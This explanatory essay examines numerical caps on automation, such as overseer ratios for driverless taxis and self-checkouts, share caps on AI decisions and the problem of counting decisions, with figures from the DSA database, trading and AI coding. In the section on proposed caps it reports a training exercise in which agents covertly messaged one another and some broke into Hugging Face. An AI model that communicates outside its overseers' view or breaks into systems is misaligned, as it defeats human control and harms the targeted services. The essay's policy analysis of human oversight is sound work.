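# Numerical caps on automation: shares of decisions, numbers of agents and overseer ratios

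## What a numerical cap on automation is

A numerical cap on automation is a rule that sets a specific number as the limit on how much people may delegate to machines. The Chinese Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) allow a company that runs fully autonomous taxis to replace the safety officer in the car with a remote one if the city government approves and each remote officer watches at most three vehicles. Some people now want similar limits for AI in general, such as a cap on the share of decisions that AI makes or on the number of AI agents (AI systems that pursue a goal over several steps and act through software or machines) that one person may be responsible for.

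Most of these rules are meant to ensure human control, which is people's ability to notice what a system does, judge it, and change the outcome in time. Because no instrument measures that ability directly, rule-makers count something else, such as taxis, and hope that the count reflects how much control people have.

### The parts of a cap

In the Chinese rule, the unit of delegation (the thing counted) is a fully autonomous taxi. The regulator divides the number of taxis by the number of remote safety officers and compares the result with a threshold of three. A working cap also needs a counting period, someone to report the count, and a penalty, but the guidelines give little detail on these.

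The guidelines set no period for measuring the ratio. If a firm employs 90 remote officers in three equal shifts and runs 270 taxis around the clock, it has three taxis for each officer on the payroll but nine for each officer on duty. The operator must file with the local transport, police and emergency authorities a safety plan that covers staffing, but there is no specific penalty for breaching the ratio. Local officials can order a company to fix a major hazard and can also use general safety law. The guidelines are still a trial version, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had seen no final version when it published an English translation in October 2025. Binding national safety standards for autonomous vehicles were only a proposal in April 2026, according to Sidley's *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026).

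American grocery shops offer more complete specimens. Since September 2025 the city of Long Beach, California, has required one employee for every three self-checkout stations, and that employee may not have other tasks that interfere with watching them. Enforcement runs through private lawsuits, as California Employment Law Report's *Long Beach Cracks Down on Self-Checkout* (2025) explains. Rhode Island followed in June 2026 with the first statewide law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027; Rosenquist and Stilley (2026), in *From Long Beach to Providence*, describe its exemptions and fines. Side by side, the three rules look like this:

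| Part | China, driverless taxis | Long Beach, self-checkout | Rhode Island, self-checkout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unit counted | Fully autonomous taxi | Self-checkout station | Self-checkout station in operation |
| Divided by | Remote safety officers | Employees who watch the stations | Manual checkout stations in operation |
| Threshold | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Period | None given | Whenever more than one station is open | 8 a.m. to 8 p.m., except in emergencies and severe weather |
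| Who reports | The operator, to local authorities | Customers and employees, by suing | Customers and employees, by complaint to the state labor department |
| Penalty | None specific to the ratio | $100 per employee per day, rising to $1,000 | A warning first, then up to $500 a day |

The repeated use of three is a little suspicious, because watching three taxis in traffic is hardly the same amount of work as watching three tills. In Rhode Island, at least, the figure seems to have come from bargaining. BillTrack50, which tracks legislation, summarizes a version of the bill that required one manual checkout for every two self-service ones and allowed each store at most eight self-service stations at a time.

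The denominator of a cap matters as much as the threshold. The text that the Rhode Island Legislature passed requires one manual checkout in operation for every three self-checkouts, which limits the machines' share to three of every four open checkouts. But UFCW (2026), the grocery workers' union that hosted the signing, announced the law as a ratio of one worker to three self-checkouts. These are different rules, because a cashier scanning groceries at a manual checkout is not watching the machines, and a store could satisfy either rule while breaking the other.

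### Three families

Caps differ mainly in what they count and what they divide by, and the ones that matter for AI fall into three families. A share cap limits the fraction of decisions or economic activity that machines handle. For example, it could let machines make at most 60% of a bank's loan decisions. An overseer ratio limits the number of machines or agents per overseer on duty, where an overseer is a person charged with checking, guiding or stopping automated systems. Such a rule could allow at most ten AI agents per accountable employee. The third family limits computing power per overseer. For instance, a rule could allow each licensed supervisor a fixed amount of inference compute, the computing power used to run a trained AI model rather than to train it.

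Overseer ratios already exist in official rules, but the ones above cover only taxis and checkouts. Share caps are harder to find, though Rhode Island has one for checkout stations. *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* (Khan, 2026) surveys American bills that require a "human in the loop", a person with some part in an automated decision. A 2025 Texas law in the survey bars algorithms from denying healthcare benefits, which amounts to a share cap of zero on one narrow class of decisions. A 2026 Washington law requires a physician to review every algorithmic denial. None of the laws and bills that Khan describes sets an intermediate limit, such as 30% or 70%.

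There seems to be no law that caps computing power per overseer, and hardly any proposal for one. People who want to prevent superintelligence have suggested hard limits on computing power, with a starting figure of 10^20 operations per second for an AI model's output. These limits restrict how powerful each system can be and don't depend on the number of overseers, so one person could still run any number of systems below the limit.

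### Why anyone wants to limit the total

In January 2025, Jan Kulveit and co-authors argued that people could lose control of AI even if no system turns against its makers, which is the scenario behind most such fears. They called this "gradual disempowerment". In their account, economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because none of these systems can run without people. Firms need workers, governments need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, any of whom can refuse, and cultures depend on what people choose to make and pass on. This dependence gives ordinary people leverage that nobody had to design, and it is easy to overlook because it has always been there.

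When machines take over one task at a time, each step can be sensible on its own, and a firm that holds back may lose to one that does not. But each step also makes states and firms depend a little less on people, which reduces people's leverage over them. A state that gets its revenue from automated firms and its policing from machines has less reason to heed its citizens. Losses in one area then spread to others. Companies that don't need workers can spend their wealth on shaping the law, and the new law can speed up automation. Kulveit and co-authors think this could end with people permanently unable to command resources or influence outcomes, which they count as an existential catastrophe even if no AI system ever disobeys an instruction.

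The step from lost work to lost influence is the most open to doubt. Shareholders and pensioners still receive money from firms they do no work for. A critic may say that people can likewise let machines do everything else, as long as they keep their votes and property titles. The reply is that votes and titles hold today because officials, judges and police officers, who are people, enforce them. The main question is whether formal rights would survive if their enforcement were automated too, and there is no historical precedent to check.

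If the argument is at least partly right, approving AI uses one by one will not help much, because there may be no single use that a careful regulator would refuse. Moon and Boudreaux (2026) describe the same danger in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, where no single change looks catastrophic. A numerical cap limits the total amount of delegation without judging each use, much as a fishing quota limits the total catch to protect the stock.

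### The appeal of a number

A limit on the total can be written in words instead of numbers, and lawmakers mostly prefer words. The proposed No Robot Bosses Act, which appears in the *AI Accountability Agenda* from Senator Markey's office, would forbid employers from "primarily relying" on automated systems when they hire, fire or promote. Lawyers could argue for years about whether an employer is primarily relying on software if a manager spends four seconds approving each of its recommendations. Khan finds bills that demand "oversight", "significant oversight", "review", "meaningful review" and "affirmative review", and warns that even a cursory review can become an escape clause. A numerical limit can be easier to check, since an inspector can count the tills in a shop in about a minute.

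Competition is another reason to set a common number. *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises* (Fauchet, 2026) argues that a company with stricter standards than its rivals falls behind them, so voluntary limits reward whoever ignores them. A common number removes that penalty because every competitor gives up the same thing, but only within the borders where the number applies. California Employment Law Report, which writes for employers, complains that Long Beach's ordinance restricts local shops while neighboring cities modernize freely. It also claims that the ordinance regulates automation "out of existence", which is hard to believe when each employee may watch three machines. The complaint about borders is fair, though, and Fauchet makes the same one about countries.

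Fauchet writes in support of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who has proposed that AI developers agree on common capability limits, which would restrict what AI systems can do. A cap on automation restricts how much people hand over to these systems, however capable they are. Adopting either limit would not put the other in place.

### Who has proposed caps on AI

Few people have proposed a specific number for a cap on automation. The most explicit proposal of 2025 and 2026 is in *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (Davenport, 2026). Davenport, who has co-written a book on AI agents, wants governments to outlaw large swarms of them and believes that people can keep track of "perhaps fewer than ten". Current practice far exceeds that number. Davenport cites the about 10,000 agents that OpenAI set to work on the Navier-Stokes problem in mathematics, and an OpenAI training exercise in which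 1,200 agents found a way to message one another and 700 went on to break into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

The figure of ten is a guess, and Davenport offers no measurement to support it. It is also unclear whether the limit is ten agents in total or ten per overseer. Davenport writes that above this level no person "or group of them" could follow what the agents are doing. Taken literally, this caps the total number of agents, and hiring more overseers would not raise the cap. A ratio of ten agents per overseer would let a company with 1,000 overseers run 10,000 agents.

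Moon and Boudreaux, writing for the research organization RAND, recommend that policymakers consider minimum requirements for human presence in groups whose agreement settles an outcome, in areas such as democratic government, military applications and critical infrastructure. These minimums, which would vary by domain, are the counterpart of a cap on machines. They also propose ways to measure who holds decisive power, which a share cap would need too.

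Other papers give reasons for an overseer ratio but don't propose a figure. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) borrows the concept of span of control from management research, where it means the number of workers one manager can manage effectively. The paper considers it crucial to establish how many agents an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or an unacceptable error rate. Until researchers have answered that question, a regulator who set a ratio would be guessing, as Davenport is. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) suggests that the speed and volume of an agent's actions already strain legal accountability when one person oversees one agent. If so, even one agent per person may be too many, which is a difficulty for supporters of ratios.

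*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* instead calls for people to step in at defined points according to the risk and reversibility of an action, with requirements that loosen as an agent proves reliable. A flat cap can't adjust for any of these factors, so ten agents that sort email count the same as ten agents that move money.

### The first objection, and three tests

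An obvious objection is that a cap may measure the wrong thing. Even a perfectly enforced ratio fixes only how many people are present, not what they are able to do. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that extended use of AI wears down the skills that reliable oversight requires. If they are right, an overseer with three machines may have real control in the first year and much less in the fifth, while the reported ratio stays at three. Theirs is a position paper. How fast these skills fade in a particular job would have to be measured, but the objection does not depend on the speed.

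The objection does not rule out every cap, because many useful rules rely on rough proxies. A speed limit ignores the driver's skill and the state of the brakes, but it still prevents deaths. Whether the objection defeats a particular cap depends on how rough the proxy is, and three questions help to judge that.

A cap on the number of AI agents requires a way to count them. Taxis can be counted by their license plates, but agents are harder to count because they may start copies of themselves, hand work to sub-agents or exist for only two seconds. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) observe that the European Union's AI Act rests on a tacit assumption that regulators can draw a boundary around an AI system when someone puts it to use, and that agents strain this assumption. A cap on agents would require regulators to draw the same boundary.

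A cap on the number of agents may be easy to manipulate. A company that had to halve its number of agents might merge them in pairs, so that each did twice the work. The reported number would fall by half, but the amount of automated work would stay the same.

Another question is whether changing the number changes how much control people have. If it does, lowering the ratio from ten agents per person to five should help people catch more errors early enough to act.

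## What counts as one decision

A share cap limits the fraction of decisions in a field that machines may make, so applying it requires counting both the machines' decisions and the total. Decisions are harder to count than taxis or tills because an inspector can't point at them, and philosophers have argued since the 1950s about how to count even very simple acts.

### One act or several

Elizabeth Anscombe described a man who moves his arm and in doing so operates a pump, refills a house's water supply and poisons the people inside. She asked whether he performs four actions or one. *Actions and Other Events* (Pfeifer, 1989) traces the whole debate over how to count actions to that question. Anscombe answered that he performs one, because in those circumstances moving his arm is poisoning the household. Donald Davidson likewise held that a person who flips a switch, turns on the light,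 illuminates the room and unknowingly alerts a prowler performs one action with four descriptions.

Alvin Goldman held that each description picks out a separate act. On this view, two acts are the same only if they share an agent, a time and a property, and flipping a switch is a different property from turning on a light. Goldman argued that people turn on the light by flipping the switch, but they don't flip the switch by turning on the light. Nothing can stand in a one-way relation to itself, so there must be two acts. Goldman also argued that acts differ in their effects, since pulling a trigger causes a gun to fire, but it sounds wrong to say that killing the victim does. Anscombe's side can reply that a sentence may sound wrong and still be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* gives the example of a man who "married his widow", which is true even though she wasn't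 a widow at the time.

These theories concern people, and it is disputable whether software acts at all in their sense. A regulator who used either one to count decisions would also get strange results. Goldman's count has no upper limit, because on his theory pumping, pumping at noon and pumping while smiling are different acts. Suppose a bank's model settles 90 cases and its staff settle 10. If the bank lists each machine result under one description and each staff result under nine (such as "approved the loan", "approved it against advice" and "approved it with a lower limit"), the machine share falls from 90% to 50%.

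Davidson's way of counting acts errs in the opposite direction. He held that people only ever move their bodies, and that everything else is a consequence of those movements. On this view, a manager who presses one key to confirm 500 refusals performs one act, while a model that issues 500 refusals separately seems to perform 500.

Ordinary intuition does not settle the matter either. In *How Many Theories of Act Individuation Are There?*, Ulatowski (2008) gave 75 philosophy students one of two versions of the pump story. In both, the worker knows what is in the water and cares only about getting paid. When the water carried poison and the household died, 61% of students said operating the pump and poisoning the people were the same thing. When it carried an antibiotic and the household recovered, 87% said operating the pump and saving the people were distinct. This is one small study, but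 it is a reason not to leave the count to common sense, since an inspector might find one decision where the result was bad and two where it was good.

The count also depends on how detailed the question is. In a 2007 study by Brian Wansink and Jeffery Sobal, 154 people estimated that they made 14.4 decisions a day about food and drink. The researchers then asked them separately about when, what, how much, where and with whom for a typical meal, multiplied the answers by the number of meals, snacks and drinks, and arrived at 226.7, almost sixteen times the first figure. They took the difference to be "mindless" decisions. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *The myth of 200 daily food decisions* instead attributes it to people giving higher totals whenever a question is split into parts. *The (mis-)measurement of food decisions* (Claassen, Mata and Hertwig, 2025) adds that existing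 theories of decision-making offer little help in choosing between such counts.

### One bank, three shares

Suppose a bank receives 10,000 loan applications in a year. Its model settles 9,000 of them alone and refers 1,000 to staff with a recommendation, which staff follow in 950 cases. The share of decisions that AI makes could be almost anything:

| What counts as making the decision | By AI | By people | AI share |
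| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Issuing the result | 9,000 | 1,000 | 90% |
| Having one's view prevail | 9,950 | 50 | 99.5% |
| Setting the lending policy | 0 | 1 (the board) | 0% |

Each of these counts is arithmetically correct, and a bank could defend any of them in good faith. Which one is relevant depends on the purpose of the cap. If the cap is meant to keep institutions dependent on people's work, in line with the gradual-disempowerment argument, the relevant figure is 90%, because 1,000 files still need a person. The 99.5% figure is closer if the aim is to ensure that people's judgment affects the outcome, since staff overruled the model only 50 times.

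Crediting the model with all 950 agreements overstates its share if staff would have reached some of those results without seeing the recommendation. If they would have done so in 900 cases, the model changed only 50 of the referred results, and its share is 9,050 out of 10,000, or 90.5%. The bank could estimate this by having staff judge a sample of files before they see the model's recommendation. But counting only changed results would be misleading if the bank did it for all 10,000 files, because a model that always agreed with what staff would have done would score zero, even if the bank had dismissed the staff.

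How decisions are counted matters most when there is a limit to meet. If a regulator capped the AI share of loan decisions at 60% and counted by who issues the result, the bank could comply by referring 3,000 more files to staff. The official share would fall from 90% to 60%. But if staff still followed the model's recommendation 95% of the time, the share of cases in which the outcome matched that recommendation would fall only from 99.5% to 98%.

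Lenders argue for something close to the 0% figure. AFSA (2026), a trade association for consumer lenders, asked Colorado to treat documented and consistently applied cut-offs as policy rules when it judges whether a machine has influenced a credit decision. AFSA reasons that the software only does what a clerk with a rulebook would do. That is convincing for a rule such as "refuse anyone who went bankrupt in the last two years", because the board could have worked out every result in advance by hand. It is much less convincing for a model that has learned from data, since the directors who approved it could not tell an applicant what it would recommend. Credit-score cut-offs, which AFSA also lists, fall in between because the board chooses the cut-off but a statistical model determines who falls below it.

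### Cases that resist counting

When a threshold determines outcomes, the automated share of decisions can be close to zero or close to 100%, depending on how decisions are counted. Suppose the head of a tax office orders an audit of every return with deductions above $20,000, and software applies the order to a million returns. This could count as one human decision or a million machine decisions. Now suppose that a model picked the $20,000 figure and clerks apply it by hand. Counting results would give a million human decisions, although no clerk had any choice. Counting only steps that leave some discretion would be more sensible, and it gives one decision in each case. But someone would then have to judge how much discretion each step leaves, and a log of results doesn't contain that information.

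Long chains of small steps are even harder to count. In *Does the human still make the decision?*, benjosaur, who builds AI tools in government, describes using AI to sort replies to public consultations into themes. Officials still choose the policy, but the themes affect which policies look reasonable to them, so part of the choice is made before they start. Such a chain has no obvious number of decisions. The philosopher Michael Thompson makes a similar point about pushing a stone. Anyone who pushes it from one place to another also pushes it half the way, and half of that, so every such action contains a smaller one.

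Defaults make it hard to tell whether a person or the machine made a decision, because agreement and inattention look the same in a log. If an insurer's claims form opens with "deny" already selected and the adjuster clicks through to the next case, the log shows a human denial. The insurer could instead attribute every unchanged default to the machine, but that would include cases where an adjuster read the whole file and agreed.

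A decision not to act often leaves no record. Suppose fraud software checks a million card payments and blocks 200, while staff examine 1,000 payments and block 300. The software made 40% of the decisions if only blocked payments count, but 99.9% if every examined payment counts. The second count seems fairer, since letting a fraudulent payment through can do as much harm as blocking an honest one. It also puts the machine's share close to 100% in nearly any screening system.

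Rankings combine several of these difficulties. Suppose software ranks 400 job applicants, and a recruiter reads the top ten files and hires one person. If only the hire counts as a decision, the machine share is zero. But nobody read the other 390 applications, and if each rejection also counts, the software made 390 of the 400 decisions, or 97.5%.

### Where the law draws the line

Legislators have had to deal with some of these cases to give people rights when a machine decides something about them. They had to settle when a decision has occurred and whether a machine made it, but they did not need to count decisions.

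Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on explicit consent. The regulation does not define "decision". The EU's Court of Justice considered what the word covers in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved.

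A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When OQ asked to see the data behind it, SCHUFA disclosed her score and the general method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The court disagreed and read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a credit score. It relied on the German court's finding that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was insufficient. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision when the score plays such a determining role.

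The court worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it generally doesn't know how the agency calculated it. That is a good reason to place the decision at the agency, but it makes counting harder because whether a score is a decision now depends on what somebody else does with it. In its note *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22*, the law firm TLT expects agencies to ask lenders for assurances that they do not "draw strongly" on the scores. An agency could sell the same score to two banks and make a decision in one case but not in the other, and it could not tell which from its own records.

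Some applications could also be counted twice. The court did not decide whether the bank's refusal could also be an automated decision. If it is, a rejected applicant has received two decisions, and a bank that uses an outside scoring agency could have 20,000 decisions to report for 10,000 applications.

Colorado's legislators have written a more detailed definition into a new law. The governor signed it on May 14, 2026, replacing the state's 2024 AI act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI developer xAI delays it. The attorney general has to adopt detailed rules by the same date, and these were still an interim draft at a public hearing on October 26.

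The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* defines a "consequential decision" as a decision, determination or action about a consumer that relates to access, eligibility, selection or pay in one of seven fields: education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, healthcare and essential government services. This definition is circular. It identifies the subjects covered but not where one decision ends and the next begins. The bill excludes routine scheduling, advertising, search, product recommendations and content moderation. It also excludes software that only summarizes information for a human reviewer, which is a problem if benjosaur is right that a summary can shape the choice that follows.

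The law applies when a machine's output "materially influences" such a decision, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for instance by scoring or ranking people. Under the interim draft of the rules, the state presumes that an output influenced the decision if it concerns the person, the decision-maker reviewed it and it is consistent with the outcome. Crenshaw (2026) describes this presumption in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, a law firm's guide to the earlier draft from August, notes that a recruiter who hires from the top of a ranked list would trigger the presumption.

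For the bank above, this presumption covers the 950 cases in which staff followed the model. Adding the 9,000 that the model decided alone brings the automated share to 99.5%. But the draft also lets companies rebut the presumption by showing that they consistently applied a hard cut-off. A bank whose board had set firm cut-offs for every application might argue that its share was close to zero. The same rule could thus produce two of the three figures in the table, depending on the bank's evidence.

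Crenshaw objects that the presumption mistakes correlation for causation, because it also covers a trained reviewer who independently reaches the same conclusion. The objection is correct, and in the example it would apply to 900 of the 950 agreements. The presumption is still reasonable for single disputes, since the company holds the records and can show that its reviewer worked independently. It would work badly for a cap, because nobody would know the share until the company and the state had argued over hundreds of files.

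Other legal wording would change the count again. The technology trade group CCIA (2026) prefers California's regulations, which apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Under that test, the 1,000 referred applications could count as human decisions if the staff review was genuine, which would bring the bank's share back to 90%. Colorado has also changed its own test. Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework* describes the "substantial factor" test in the state's 2024 act as a lower bar, since the system only had to assist with a decision and be capable of altering it. DLA Piper (2026) observes that the list of consequential decisions stayed largely the same. If Colorado had also had a share cap, a bank's reported share could have dropped between the two laws without any change in how it lent money.

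### Whether a convention is enough

A supporter of caps can answer that lawmakers only need a counting convention that everyone follows, as they have for votes and taxable transactions, rather than the true number of decisions. Goldman's theory has a term for acts that depend on conventions. *Act individuation and basic acts* (2004), a University of Notre Dame seminar handout, explains that moving a chess piece can "conventionally generate" a checkmate because the rules make the one count as the other. Similarly, election law makes a mark on a ballot count as a vote.

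Courts also count offenses without a settled theory of what counts as one action. Pfeifer repeats an example from the philosopher Monroe Beardsley about a New Jersey woman who shot her boyfriend. She received ten years for manslaughter and seven each for possessing a deadly weapon and possessing it with intent to injure. Beardsley wondered how the two possession offenses could be separate crimes if they were not separate actions, but the court only had to apply the statutes.

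This reply defeats the purely philosophical objection. If a legislature declares that each letter refusing a loan is one decision, then it counts as one under the cap, however Anscombe or Goldman would have counted it. Claassen, Mata and Hertwig similarly advise defining food decisions in concrete terms for a particular context.

But votes and taxes are unusually easy cases. An electoral roll limits the number of votes, so nobody can gain influence by splitting one vote into ten. A sales tax usually depends on the amount of money that changes hands, so splitting a $1,000 sale into ten $100 sales leaves the tax unchanged. A count of decisions has neither safeguard, so an organization can lower its machine share by splitting its human decisions into smaller ones or bundling its automated ones. Weighting each decision by the money or harm at stake would remove some of this freedom, if people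 could agree on the weights.

A convention for counting decisions works best where something other than the cap already defines what one decision is. A loan refusal, for example, concerns one application, has a date and ends the matter unless the applicant appeals. The applicant knows about it and can complain if the bank's records are wrong. Benefit decisions and insurance denials are similar, and the EU already makes online platforms file a record for each post they remove or restrict. Colorado's law would help with such counts. It requires companies to keep relevant records for at least three years and to notify people within 30 days when a machine has materially influenced a decision against them, so an inspector could count the notices.

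The law also defines "meaningful human review" as review by a trained person who can override the result, considers the primary evidence and does not default to the system's output. A regulator could require the review of a referred loan to meet that standard before counting it as a human decision. This would cost more than counting signatures, because inspectors would have to examine a sample of files, but it would stop a bank from meeting a 60% cap with staff who approve whatever the model recommends.

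None of this applies well to AI agents with open-ended tasks. Suppose a company tells an agent to cut its spending on suppliers. The agent reads 300 contracts, sets aside 220 as not worth renegotiating, writes to 80 suppliers and drafts 12 new contracts, which a manager signs. The manager made all 12 decisions if we count signed contracts, but the agent made 80 if we count letters sent and 300 if we count contracts considered. Arguably, the company made a single decision when it assigned the task.

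The agent's log would not settle how many decisions it made, because the entries depend on how engineers built the software. One version might send all 80 letters with a single command and another might use 80 commands. If a legislature declared that each command is a decision, engineers could change a company's share by rewriting a few lines of code. The legislature could instead count only signed contracts, which are standard, final and easy to find in the files, but the figures would then omit the 220 suppliers that the agent set aside. A legislature could therefore write a cap on AI's share of loan refusals today, but it has no workable unit for a cap on AI's share of all decisions.

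## Measured shares of decisions and output handled by machines

The largest attempt to count automated decisions is probably the public Digital Services Act Transparency Database, which the European Commission opened in September 2023. The EU's Digital Services Act requires an online platform that removes or restricts a user's post to send that user a "statement of reasons". The platform must also file the statement in the database, without personal data, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. No law caps the automated share of these decisions, but a cap would need figures much like those the platforms file.

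### The EU's database

The European Commission's *API and Schema* describes two compulsory fields about automation in every statement. One records whether software detected the content, and the other records whether the decision was fully, partially or not automated. Platforms also choose one of 16 categories, such as scams or self-harm, and state whether the content was illegal or only broke their own terms. One statement can cover several restrictions, so removing a video and suspending its owner's account may count as a single decision.

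In early September 2026, the front page of the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over the previous 180 days and gave the fully automated share as 43%. In July, the Commission had listed 3.07 billion for a window of about the same length.

The 43% is a percentage of restrictions. When software scans a post and leaves it up, the platform files no statement, so the figure omits what is probably most of the software's work. The figure also depends heavily on Google Shopping. Maynard, in *From Aggregate Reports to Individual Decisions*, used the Commission's tools to add up the statements and found that Google Shopping files the large majority of them, almost all for product listings that it removes as out of scope. A change in how Google Shopping labels those removals could move the EU-wide share more than any change by Facebook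 or TikTok.

Figures for single platforms are more informative, but they have problems of their own. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected all 630 million statements that the eight largest social media platforms filed for the second half of 2025. They compared these with the summary reports that the same law makes each platform publish. The two sources should describe the same activity, and often they don't:

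| Platform | Statements in the database | Automation in the database | The platform's own report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook | 184.1 million | None fully automated | Extensive automation |
| TikTok | 169.3 million | 91% fully automated | A similar share |
| Pinterest | 169.1 million | 99% partially automated | Mostly full automation |
| Instagram | 53.2 million | None fully automated | Extensive automation |
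| X | 0.2 million | Almost none automated | 20.9 million actions missing from the database |

For Facebook, the two sources differ mostly in labeling, and their figures are close once partial and full automation count as one category. Labeling can still change a share substantially. TikTok's fully automated decisions alone make up 24% of all statements from the eight platforms. If Pinterest changed its label from "partially" to "fully" automated, the combined share would rise by another 27 percentage points without any change in how Pinterest moderates. A platform could honestly use either label, for instance when a reviewer judges one image and software then removes 10,000 copies of it.

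The totals disagree too. YouTube reported taking 30 million actions on its own initiative against user content that broke its terms, but the database contains only 170,000. For advertisements, YouTube's two totals are within 2% of each other, yet the automated shares still differ widely, so missing records can't fully explain the difference. X marks almost all of its entries as decisions made without automation on the same day the user posted, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible.

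Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, audited 353 million records from the database's first 100 days, and Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024) checked 131 million from November 2023. Both teams found that some platforms described heavy automation in their reports but labeled their database entries differently. The mismatch continued after the Commission introduced common templates in July 2025. Trujillo and colleagues suspect that separate teams inside the companies prepare the two filings. Even if that innocent explanation is right, the mismatch should worry supporters of a cap. Platforms currently gain little by understating automation in the database, but a cap would give them a financial reason to do so wherever a label is ambiguous.

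### Trading, code and chat

EU law calls financial trading algorithmic when a computer sets details of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, with little or no human intervention. This includes trades where a fund manager decides to buy a million shares and software splits the purchase into thousands of small orders, so a high share of algorithmic trading doesn't mean that machines choose the investments.

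The result also depends on whether the percentage is of value traded or of orders. In 2014 the European Securities and Markets Authority, the EU's markets regulator, published a study of high-frequency trading, the fastest kind of algorithmic trading, in 100 stocks during May 2013. High-frequency trading made up 24% of the value traded when the regulator counted firms whose main business was such trading, and 43% when it counted traders who changed or canceled orders very quickly. By the same two methods, it made up 58% and 76% of orders. Most orders never lead to a trade, which is why some exchanges limit trading messages separately. The levels have surely changed since 2013, but a regulator who wanted to cap the share today would still have to choose among these four measures.

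In a March 2026 report on how customers use its model Claude, Anthropic (2026) found that automated trading and market operations had at least doubled in three months as a share of the requests that customers' software sends to the model. This share of requests can't be converted into a share of market volume.

Headline figures for software usually refer to new code. Google's chief executive said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous fall, and that engineers approved it. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) contrasts this with a survey by the software company Sonar, in which 1,149 professionals estimated that AI had generated or "significantly assisted" 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. Nobody has measured the share for the whole industry.

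Anthropic has published several figures about itself, and they differ widely. Ghosh (2026) reports in *80% Code Used In Claude Is Written By Claude, Claims Anthopic* that Claude generates more than 80% of the new production code the company merges. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour worked by employees, or 86% of all hours. But Claude "leads" only 26% of the company's AI research and development work, Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Under a legal cap of 50%, Anthropic would be far over the limit on either of the first two measures and comfortably within it on the third.

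Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes close to counting decisions directly. It covers about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. A language model listed every meaningful decision in each session, classified it as planning (what to do) or execution (how to do it), and attributed it to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions.

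Merging the two figures into one share would not work well, because the result would depend on how finely the model divides the work into decisions. Suppose a session contains 10 planning decisions and 40 execution decisions, split between Claude and the user in those proportions. Claude makes 3 of the first and 32 of the second, or 70% of the total. If the model had grouped the execution steps into only 10 decisions, Claude's share would be 11 out of 20, or 55%. The researchers sensibly keep the categories apart. They also leave out sessions that run without a user present, which make up a substantial part of all use and are presumably where people decide least.

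The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, classifies whole conversations as "automation", where the user hands over a task, or "augmentation", where the user learns, gets feedback or works on the task with Claude. In the January edition, Anthropic (2026) put automation at 41% of chat conversations in January 2025, about 49% that August and 45% that November. The trade publication PPC Land reported that augmentation was 53% in February 2026, one point higher than in November.

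Delegation seems to have leveled off in these figures since the summer of 2025, but coding was moving from chat to more automated tools at the time, and work that moves there drops out of the chat figures. Each conversation or session also counts as one, however many exchanges it contains. In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) reports that the median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 exchanges, while the median Claude Code session that did so contained a single human prompt. The classification is also debatable, since "automation" includes cases where the user asks for an edited email and then for a more casual version, which some people would call collaboration.

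### AI's share of economic output

A cap on AI's share of the whole economy would need a measure of output. The usual one is value added, which is a firm's sales minus what it buys from other firms. Statisticians credit value added to firms and industries, not to tools, and divide it mainly into wages and profits. Suppose a law firm sells a contract for $1,000 and pays an AI company $10 for the model that drafted it. If the law firm bought nothing else, it has added $990 of value, and the AI company has added at most $10. AI's share is 1% if we count the AI company's revenue, but it could be close to 100% if we credit the model with the whole contract. The national accounts can't settle which figure to use, because the firm would report the same $1,000 sale if a lawyer had written every word.

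Falling prices make revenue an even worse guide to use. If customers buy a million drafts at $10 each in one year and five million at $1 each in the next, use grows fivefold while spending falls from $10 million to $5 million. In an otherwise unchanged economy, AI's measured share would fall by about half. Statistical offices correct for price changes when they calculate growth, but shares of a year's output are normally calculated at that year's prices.

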